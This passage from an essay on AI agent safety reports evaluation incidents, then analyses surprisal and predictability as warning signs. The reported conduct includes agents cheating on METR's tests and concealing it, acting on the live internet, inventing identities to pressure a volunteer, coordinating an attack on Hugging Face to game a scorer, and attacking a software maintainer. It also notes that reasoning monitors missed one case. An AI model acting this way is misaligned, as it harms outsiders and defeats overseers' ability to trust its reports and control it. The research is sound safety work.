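If carelessness is the main problem, reminding agents to be careful should reduce it. Shayegani and colleagues tested two reminders. In a "contextual" prompt, they told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and ethics. In a "reflective" prompt, they also told it to pause before every step and think about what it had done so far. For some of the agents, the table gives the percentage of tasks in which they showed blind pursuit and, in brackets, the percentage in which they carried it out.

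| Model | No reminder | Contextual | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 (38.9) | 22.2 (12.2) | 21.1 (14.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 (54.1) | 52.1 (34.4) | 44.4 (31.1) |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 (45.5) | 68.8 (33.3) | 61.1 (29.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 (57.7) | 88.8 (51.1) | 82.1 (50.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 (21.1) | 83.3 (21.1) | 88.8 (16.7) |
| Average of all nine | 80.8 (41.3) | 65.2 (30.0) | 61.4 (27.3) |

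The reminder cut Claude Opus 4's rate by two thirds, so the model evidently could detect most of the problems but had not been checking for them. The reminder reduced DeepSeek-R1's rate far less. Even with the better of the two prompts, agents carried out the unwanted action in more than a quarter of tasks on average.

Some of the remaining failures are odd because the agent had noticed the problem. With the contextual prompt in place, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, recommended a setting that would restrict them to their owner, and then typed the insecure command anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 20,000 GB of swap space on a 54 GB disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had requested it. Both agents could be called obedient, since they did what the user asked, but a person in their position would probably have stopped to check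 with the user first. Some agent designs include that step.

These models were from 2025, and later ones still have the problem. Jones and colleagues tested the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus using the 30 starting requests that had produced the most severe harm in Haiku. Human reviewers confirmed harm in up to 60% of the operating-system requests and up to 80% of those that involved several applications. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the successor to 4.5, the figures were 80% and 70%, though the researchers had done only a preliminary manual check of those results.

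### Cheating on measured tasks

Exploitation is easiest to recognise when an agent's score depends on a test that it can tamper with. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered such exploitation in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

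GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
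|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

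GPT-5.6 Sol could read the instructions as well as pursue the score, and in some cases it broke rules in them. METR says the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rules may have been unclear in some runs. But METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

METR had expected cheating of some kind, since it already had a standard rule for scoring it. It could not list the particular exploits in advance, and had to look for them run by run. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model behaved, because a developer that can detect cheating would probably detect worse tendencies too. It would worry more if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR reports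 changing no conclusions as a result.

### Agents that acted outside the exercise

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had gone beyond the computers set aside for a test and acted on the real internet. Each case happened during an evaluation of hacking skill, in which the agent's task is to attack something.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in a total of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

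In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer reviewing the code. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test, but it writes that the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

The conditions were unusual, and AISI describes them in detail:

- It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.
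- It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity by these models.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people.
- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules.
- Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour.

The prompt mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The 10 runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found these messages and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

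According to AISI, the agents took these actions to complete the task, and deception emerged as a by-product. The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. It resembles the wish in "The Monkey's Paw", since the agents pursued the requested goal in a way that harmed people not mentioned in the request.

The best-known incident took place at OpenAI that July, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran a large number of agents, each in its own sealed-off environment, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Agents used it to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR and judged, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,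 that the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Even people who study such risks had not expected the attack. One of the investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

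The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of large-scale exploitation. The agents aimed to satisfy the scorer, much as the desk robot would aim to satisfy a camera pointed at the desk, and they found a route to it through another company's computers.

### Telling recklessness from a mistake

Anthropic's own incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) found four cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems while playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player must retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Their instructions also did not specify which systems the exercise covered.

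In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. If the models believed this, they had misunderstood their situation, and designers would not object to an agent attacking a computer it thinks is fictional. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

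What changed its view was a series of experiments. Researchers restarted a model from some point in the recorded run, altered the evidence in front of it, and observed whether it acted differently. An agent that has made an honest mistake should stop once it sees better evidence. Three models reacted in three ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
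- An internal research model had checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered its error. In most of the repeated runs, however, it carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
- Claude Mythos 5 continued with the attack even after researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, although it became readier to admit that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

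To examine Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. The evidence was therefore clear enough to interpret correctly, but the original had interpreted it in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

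Anthropic distinguishes this "biased reasoning" from "recklessness", a willingness to keep working on the task even when that could lead to harm. Both lie between carelessness and exploitation. Mythos 5 kept looking for the flag throughout and wasn't trying to defeat the purpose of the exercise, but it had enough information to know that it should stop.

The finding weakens a method that both computer-use studies rely on, which is inferring an agent's aims from the reasoning it writes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect guide. In Anthropic's case, a program that reads agents' reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the program to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

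Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic therefore interprets the 30% figure cautiously. METR has agreed to investigate the original incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

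### Do language models prefer the normal route?

Some people who work on AI safety think that language models are much less prone to extreme solutions than the argument about high-level objectives suggests. A model that has learned to continue human text assigns a high probability to what people usually do, so on this view it favours normal behaviour without anyone having to specify what that is. If 97 of every 100 written accounts of clearing a desk mention drawers or shelves, a model that imitates them will rarely sweep the papers onto the floor, whereas a planner with the same knowledge and a preference for speed would do so every time.

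There is good evidence that agents usually avoid unsanctioned or harmful actions. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents took no unsanctioned action, even though their filters were off and their task was to break into something. On 58 of 66 ordinary tasks, Haiku did no harm in any of five attempts. Anthropic, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, said that models in a set of 2025 experiments preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they could, and turned to harmful ones after the researchers had deliberately closed off every other way.

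The usual example comes from the video game Minecraft, in which players dig up blocks and build with them. Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reproduces a first-hand account by an X user who put Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a server with human players. Sonnet sometimes brought materials back to the players' house, and it always smashed a window to get in or out instead of using the door. When someone asked it to protect a particular player, it wrote code that repeatedly moved it to the player's side, looked for threats and built a wall of blocks around the player. When the player tried to run away, it kept building the wall around them.

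The wall shows how pursuing an objective can push an unmentioned feature to an extreme. "Protect this player" doesn't mention freedom of movement, and a player who can't move is easier to keep safe. Smashing the windows looks more like a habit, though according to the account, they may have been the shortest way in.

In another example, Sonnet was asked to collect wood and took it from someone's house. People disagree about the cause. The agent may have had too poor a view of the game to realise that the blocks were a house. Even if so, the goal may still have been at fault, since "collect wood without breaking my house" would probably have prevented the damage. But those extra words would also have told the agent that there was a house, so this doesn't settle the cause. One test would be to tell the agent only that the blocks were a house and see whether it still took them.

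The Minecraft stories are weak evidence because they come from informal play with an old model, and nobody counted how often the agent behaved normally. On the same server, Claude Opus was harmless and often did nothing in the game because it was chatting. *Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations* describes a more systematic attempt. At every step, the agent received the same objective at the top of its instructions and could otherwise see only its last ten actions. The prompt emphasised one building command and the limits of the area, but the agent also tried other commands, including ones to create diamond items directly and to copy existing diamond structures. The prompt hadn't made clear which kinds of block were acceptable, so this was more exploration under a loose instruction than a deliberate breach.

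The evaluations of 2026 are a stronger reply than Minecraft. Developers first train an agent to imitate human text, then reward it for completing tasks. The later training favours whatever gets the reward, whether or not people usually write about it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models pursue something like "apparent task success", largely through a jumble of habits that worked in training rather than a single coherent goal. That would explain why a model can behave ordinarily in most tasks but cheat in those where a checker is easy to fool. It would also fit the biased reasoning in Anthropic's incidents, since the essay predicts that models will find reasons for what their habits already favour.

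The preference for normal behaviour seems to weaken most when the normal route is blocked. Agents turned to risky commands after the settings window did not work, and the prompt mistake at AISI made a legitimate solution look impossible. Something similar happened outside a test, in an incident that Anthropic (2026) recounts in a separate post on agents' misbehaviour in simulations. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which is widely used charting software, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

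Nobody knows how common such cases are in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects reports of incidents, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's own documents on recent models supplied 21 of the incidents, and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3. A company that looks harder or publishes more will seem to have more incidents, and the collection can't include incidents that companies missed or kept private.

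## What it means for an agent's behaviour to surprise a human

To find out whether surprise is a sign of danger, someone has to measure it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, supplies a measure called surprisal. It depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave beforehand to what then happened:

surprisal = −log₂ P(what happened)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

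### Surprisal for the desk robot

Suppose the owner writes down a forecast before leaving the room:

| Plan | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Drawers | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |
| Shelf | 0.099 | 3.3 bits |
| Floor | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

Finding the papers on the floor is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row. The owner can also calculate how much surprise to expect on an average morning by weighting each outcome's surprisal by that outcome's probability. This average is 0.48 bits, so the sweep's surprisal is about 9.5 bits higher than expected.

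An owner who has never thought of the sweep has not given it a probability, and treating that as a probability of zero would make the surprisal infinite. The forecast therefore needs an entry for "anything else", which would include the sweep. Surprising behaviour and unanticipated behaviour overlap but are not the same. An owner who had thought of the sweep and considered it very unlikely would be surprised by it, even though they had anticipated it.

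### Whose forecast, and when

Different people can have very different forecasts for the same robot. Suppose an engineer knows that the builders gave it a strong preference for speed, and a visitor knows nothing about it except the three plans. Their surprisals, in bits, might compare with the owner's as follows:

| Forecaster | Probabilities (drawers, shelf, floor) | Drawers | Shelf | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
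| Owner | 0.90, 0.099, 0.001 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Engineer | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Visitor | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The sweep hardly surprises the engineer, who half expected it. The visitor has no strong expectations for the robot to contradict, so nothing it does surprises them much. Low surprisal can therefore come from knowing the robot well or from knowing nothing about it.

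*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines unpredictability relative to a forecaster, as the lowest average error that any predictor in a given family can achieve within a given budget of resources such as data and computing time. In its main example, six self-driving systems have the same average performance of 62.5%. One system does worse as the road becomes more winding and another as the fog thickens, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Two others follow no pattern that a simple formula captures. The best possible forecaster can also be left with some uncertainty. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even someone who knows this has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits per toss.

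Surprisal also depends on when the forecast is made. An owner who looks at the clock at 8:58 and realises that only the sweep can finish by nine might raise the sweep's probability to 0.2, which lowers its surprisal to 2.3 bits. After one morning with papers on the floor, the owner might give the sweep a probability of 0.5 the next day. A second sweep would then have a surprisal of only 1 bit, although it makes the same mess. Anyone using surprisal therefore has to record the forecast beforehand, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected what happened.

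Human surprise is different from the agent's own prediction error, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers sometimes reward an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly, to make it explore. A robot that sweeps papers off a desk may predict exactly where they will land and still astonish its owner. If a drawer jams, the robot may have a large prediction error, while its owner isn't surprised because they know the drawer always sticks.

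The other is how unlikely a person would be to act as the agent did. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for robots that work with people, separates the model that people use to plan their own actions from the model they have of the robot. An owner would never carry papers to a drawer one sheet at a time, but might expect it of a robot with a small gripper. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance, or 13.3 bits, that a human would play its famous 37th move. A spectator who knew how AlphaGo had trained could reasonably have thought AlphaGo more likely than that to play it. Agent designs that measure departures from human behaviour may therefore penalise things that nobody would find surprising in a machine.

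### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The owner's forecast covers three plans, but it could be much more detailed. Suppose there are 40 sheets of paper on the desk and the owner considers all 40! filing orders equally likely. Any order the robot follows then has a surprisal of 159 bits, about 16 times that of the sweep, so an alarm set to 10 bits would go off every morning. Subtracting the expected surprisal removes this false alarm, since the owner expected 159 bits from any order, but the correction only works if the owner can describe their uncertainty about every detail.

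It is normal to be unsure exactly what a capable agent will do. The novelist Vernor Vinge found that he could not write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, because he could not work out what such a person would do. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty*, named after him, describes how someone can become less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of their outcome, as the agent becomes more intelligent. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a player better than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

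Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* asks what someone who is bad at chess could mean by believing that Garry Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move whoever was playing, because the guess is just the best move the weak player can find. The belief changes only the prediction of who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn, but can be confident of arriving.

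A commenter on the post objects that this is less remarkable than Yudkowsky suggests, because it is also true of any thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The objection seems right, and it makes the point more useful here, because even if the desk robot is no cleverer than its owner, the owner can foresee an empty desk without foreseeing how the robot will clear it.

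*Vingean uncertainty* shows how little the surprisal of single moves can reveal. It describes a hypothetical second chess program, RandomBlue, that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer therefore has the same forecast for each program's next move. If that forecast gives a rook sacrifice a probability of 1%, the sacrifice carries 6.6 bits of surprisal whichever program plays it. But the observer concludes that the sacrifice is probably a good move if Deep Blue plays it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

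In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict them would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out perfect prediction of everything the system does, but leaves open whether people can predict many of its decisions, or predict that it will avoid a particular one. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that we can at least rule out futures that would break the laws of physics.

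Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it, but this seems too simple. A perfect noughts and crosses player cannot surprise anyone who already knows the best moves, and Yampolskiy notes that an agent less capable than a human can be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

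These examples suggest that a safety measure should check the full result of a plan, including features that the objective doesn't mention, such as where the papers end up, whether the laptop still works, and whether anything has left the room. Checking single movements would raise an alarm whenever the robot does something clever or merely arbitrary. If the measure checks only whether the robot achieves its objective, it will miss the sweep, because all three plans leave the desk empty. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly recommends predicting indicators such as safety, because predicting an AI's full behaviour is often impractical.

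Since the sweep takes only ten seconds, the owner also needs to compare the expected result with the forecast before the robot moves. The robot could report what it expects to happen, and the owner could check whether they had considered "papers on the floor, in no order" likely. This works only if the robot predicts the result correctly and reports everything important.

Some limits on an agent's behaviour are easier to predict than its results. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Nobody at AISI could have predicted every command its agents typed during the cybersecurity tests, but staff could have predicted that no agent would pressure a volunteer on a real software project. A measure of contact with outsiders could have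 raised an alarm without anyone having to understand the rest of the attack.

### How far past behaviour constrains a forecast

Observers often predict an agent's behaviour from what they have seen it do before. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind calculated how much an observer can infer from past behaviour about what the agent will do in a new environment. They call an agent "weakly predictable" in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

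In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works for ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of ordinary patients have. Bellot and colleagues construct two possible models of the world that the AI might have learned. Both agree with everything the observer has seen, but they imply different success rates for the new patients:

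| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so either choice is possible.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment A if and only if

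P_B(good outcome and this blood pressure) + P_A(bad outcome and this blood pressure) > 1

Here P_B and P_A are the probabilities in the observed record when the AI gives treatment B or A. Their sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. No record could have ruled it out, because neither probability can exceed 0.4, the share of ordinary patients with that blood pressure, and the sum therefore cannot exceed 0.8. To rule out a treatment this way, the observer needs to have seen the relevant condition in more than half of cases.

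The theorem assumes that the AI has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in the original environment, which Bellot and colleagues call "grounding". It also assumes that the AI always chooses whatever it believes has the highest expected utility, and that the observer can see the utility it maximises. They then relax these assumptions. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other by the AI's estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number in either column would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means that the record provides no information.

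| Assumption | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI maximises a closely related proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| AI maximises something unrelated | −1 | −1 |

The observer also learns nothing if the AI knows that some condition has changed but not how. But observing the AI in several environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about which causes affect which outcomes.

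These limits apply to forecasts based only on behaviour. An owner who has watched the robot file papers on 200 mornings may have little basis for predicting what it will do when the drawers are locked. The owner might give two plans even odds, in which case either one would carry only 1 bit of surprisal. Surprisal would then provide little warning when the owner most needed it. The owner could improve the forecast by learning how the builders designed the robot or by asking the robot for its plan, but Bellot and colleagues' bounds don't account for either kind of information.

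### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

Researchers who build planning systems have long wanted robots that don't confuse the people around them. A robot plans with its own model of its actions, goal and costs, while a person watching it has a separate model of the robot, which may be wrong.

Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calculates a score for it from the distance D between the robot's plan π and the nearest plan π′ that the observer expects:

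explicability of π = −(smallest D(π, π′))

The robot then chooses the highest-scoring plan that would work. The distance could count differing actions or compare costs. In the book's example, an observer expects a robot to go straight to its goal, but the robot takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The detour is sensible, but someone who hasn't thought about the arm can't explain it.

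A common assumption about how observers predict behaviour connects this distance to surprisal. The observer expects cheap plans most but allows for some noise:

P(plan) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

A higher β means the observer expects the agent to choose the lowest-cost plan more reliably. Suppose β = 1 and the owner believes that using the shelf has a cost 2.2 units higher than using the drawers, and using the floor 6.8 units higher, perhaps because of the time needed to sort everything out again. The formula then gives probabilities of 0.90 for the drawers, 0.10 for the shelf and 0.001 for the floor, which almost exactly match the owner's forecast. Under this assumption, surprisal rises linearly with extra cost, so the two measures rank the plans in the same order.

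Distance and surprisal can still differ between situations. Suppose the office also has a side table, a chair and a windowsill, and the owner thinks that using any of them would cost 1 unit more than using the drawers. The distance between the floor and the drawers is still 6.8, but the sweep's surprisal rises from 10 to 11 bits because the robot has ignored three additional acceptable plans. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) argues that people really are more surprised in such cases, which a measure based only on distance would not capture.

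Sreedharan and colleagues replace the distance with a calculation of what the observer comes to believe about the robot. The observer starts with one or more models of the robot, plus an "unknown" model for the possibility that the observer doesn't understand the robot or that the robot has broken down. Under the unknown model, every behaviour has the same small probability. The explicability of a behaviour is the total probability that the observer, after seeing it, still gives to the other models.

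Suppose the owner begins with a 0.27% suspicion that something is wrong with the robot, in which case each plan is equally likely. This contributes 0.0009 to the probability of each plan, and the rest of the owner's forecast comes from the belief that the robot is working normally. By Bayes' rule, the explicability is:

- 0.999 for the drawers, because 0.0009 / 0.90 = 0.001
- 0.991 for the shelf, because 0.0009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.009
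- 0.1 for the floor, because 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9

The shelf carries 3.3 bits of surprisal but barely changes what the owner thinks of the robot, whereas the sweep almost convinces the owner that something is wrong. Yampolskiy recommends measuring unpredictability by this change in belief, known as Bayesian surprise. Its usual measure is the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before the event, which is 7.2 bits for the sweep and less than 0.01 bits for the shelf. As a safety measure, Bayesian surprise has an advantage over surprisal because it stays low for events that are merely uncommon. But it depends on the observer having a reasonable idea of what a faulty robot would do.

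In this literature, behaviour is predictable if an observer can tell from its beginning how it will continue. Predictability is measured as the probability of the rest of the plan, given the part already seen and the observer's model. Behaviour is legible if it reveals the goal, and legibility is measured as the probability of the true goal given the behaviour so far. The review *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) credits Dragan and colleagues with a mathematical model of the difference between predictability and legibility.

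For example, suppose an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be clearing the desk or fetching one folder, and it is actually clearing the desk. If it starts by lifting the folder, the observer learns nothing about its goal, and the legibility of that step is 0.5. Opening an empty drawer first might have a probability of 0.9 if the robot is clearing the desk and 0.1 if it is fetching the folder, which would raise the observer's probability for the true goal to 0.9.

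A plan can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the owner thinks the robot is equally likely to start from the left or the right side of the desk, both plans are explicable, but neither is predictable until the robot starts. Sweeping the papers onto the floor becomes quite predictable once the first few have fallen, but it doesn't become any more explicable. Of the three measures, explicability comes closest to surprise about what a robot has done. Predictability concerns how much surprise is still to come, and legibility concerns the robot's purpose.

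Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the conflicts with an office robot. A floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. The robot takes a route from which it can no longer reach the mail, leaving coffee as the only remaining goal. This route is legible if coffee and mail really are the only possibilities. If the manager thinks the robot might also be emptying the bins or doing something else, the same route can be both illegible and inexplicable.

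They tested their account in user studies with variations of this office, and report that people's judgements supported two of its new predictions. The first is that explicability depends on which other plans were available as well as on the distance from an expected plan. The second is that behaviour is equally explicable whether it fits one of the observer's models or several. The results support this way of ranking behaviour by how surprising people find it. Using an exact threshold such as 10 bits would also require people's stated probabilities to match how often things happen.

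### Expectation Alignment

To "expect" something can also mean to require it. A parent can expect a child to tidy their room while predicting that the room will stay a mess. Surprisal measures failed predictions, but *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses requirements to define what it means for an objective to be wrong.

Each expectation is a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. The desk owner might expect the frequency of "the desk is empty" to be above zero and the frequency of "the laptop is on the floor" to be exactly zero. The user picks a reward function using their own model of what the agent can do, and accepts it if every policy they think it could produce meets all their expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's real situation fails at least one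 expectation.

Suppose the owner believes that the robot can only lift things one at a time. Rewarding speed then seems harmless, because the fastest plan the owner thinks possible is using the shelf, which would be acceptable. But the robot can also push things, so its best policy is the sweep. On this definition, the owner's values were clear and the reward expressed them correctly in the world as the owner understood it, but the owner was wrong about what the robot could do.

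Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function can satisfy the user. For example, an agent may have two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. They will accept a reward function only if it makes the switch they believe is safe the best one to press, but pressing that switch takes the agent to the unsafe state.

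The proof works because the agent gets its reward for pressing a switch and can do nothing after arriving. If the user could reward arrival in the safe state, an agent that knew the wiring would press the correct switch, and the user would have had no reason to object to that reward beforehand. So the example is a stronger argument against rewarding the steps people think lead to a goal than against rewarding results. But Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people often build their preferred method into a reward function.

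To remedy this, they propose that the agent look for the expectations behind the reward. It works out which policies would be best in the user's model of the world. The user might want the agent to visit the states that all of these policies visit, and might forbid the states that none of them visit. The agent then looks for a policy that works in the real world, visits every state in the first group and avoids every state in the second. If there isn't one, it asks the user questions about particular states, such as "Do I need to avoid this?"

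The tests used five kinds of small grid, with up to 144 squares. On average, the method asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as a clue to the intended one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method guarantees no violations, but only if the agent already knows the user's model of the world and gets correct answers. The program took its answers from the correct list of wanted and forbidden states, so the results don't show how well real users would answer.

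Within this framework, every failed expectation surprises the user, because they accepted the reward function only after concluding that no failure was possible. Behaviour can also surprise the user without failing any expectation. In one of the grids, the robot can use a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. Seeing the robot take it would surprise the user, even if the robot met every expectation by reaching the goal and staying off the forbidden squares.

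## The argument that surprise indicates unsafe behaviour

People who study automation often treat surprise as a warning, but they seldom explain in one place why it should be one. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Designers remove the dangers they foresee.
2. The dangers that remain are therefore mostly among behaviours the designers did not foresee.
3. Behaviour that nobody foresaw surprises the people who see it.
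4. Surprising behaviour is therefore more often unsafe than expected behaviour is.

### Where each step comes from

The first step is standard practice in system safety, the branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex, partly automated systems such as aircraft. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains it through the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. Engineers identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. They then turn each hazard into a constraint on how the system works or how people may use it. For example, a builder who foresees that the desk robot might crush a laptop can limit the force of its grip.

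Designers don't always do this. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Tesla's guidance told drivers to stay attentive, which suggests the company foresaw that some would not. Dobbe recounts that American investigators found the design still let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

The second step follows from the first if some dangers remain. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), gives a reason to expect them to. People who state a task explicitly usually leave out things they care about, and they can't guard against harm to something they forgot to mention.

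For the third step, Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, defines a surprise as a machine doing something other than what its operator's mental model led them to expect. But this definition depends on the operator's expectations, not the designers'. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that designers who saw evidence of misunderstandings between pilots and cockpit automation often responded that the system had "performed as designed". The designers had foreseen behaviour that surprised the pilots. The argument therefore works best when the forecast comes from the people who looked for the dangers, or from someone with the same knowledge.

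The engineer He Wen, of the University of Alberta, assumes the fourth step in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023). Wen measures the distance d between what an operator and an AI observe or do, which is related to surprise but not identical to it. The probability of a conflict rises from 0 when d is zero to 1 when d is large, and its severity is e^d − 1. Risk is the probability times the severity. Doubling d from 1 to 2 raises the severity from 1.7 to 6.4. Wen proposes these curves without fitting them to accident records. The distance also grows when the AI is right and the person has made a mistake, so a large d doesn't show which of them is wrong.

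### A calculation with 1,000 behaviours

As a hypothetical illustration of the argument, suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely behaviours. Its designers anticipated 900 and removed most of the dangers they saw, so only 1% of the 900 remain unsafe. Nobody has examined the other 100, and 20% of those are unsafe.

| | Behaviours | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 900 | 9 | 1% |
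| Unanticipated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

Suppose also that the unanticipated behaviours surprise the observer and the others do not. Flagging every surprise then catches 20 of the 29 unsafe behaviours, and one in five flagged behaviours is unsafe. An inspector with time to examine 100 behaviours would find 20 unsafe ones by examining those flagged, but only about three by choosing at random.

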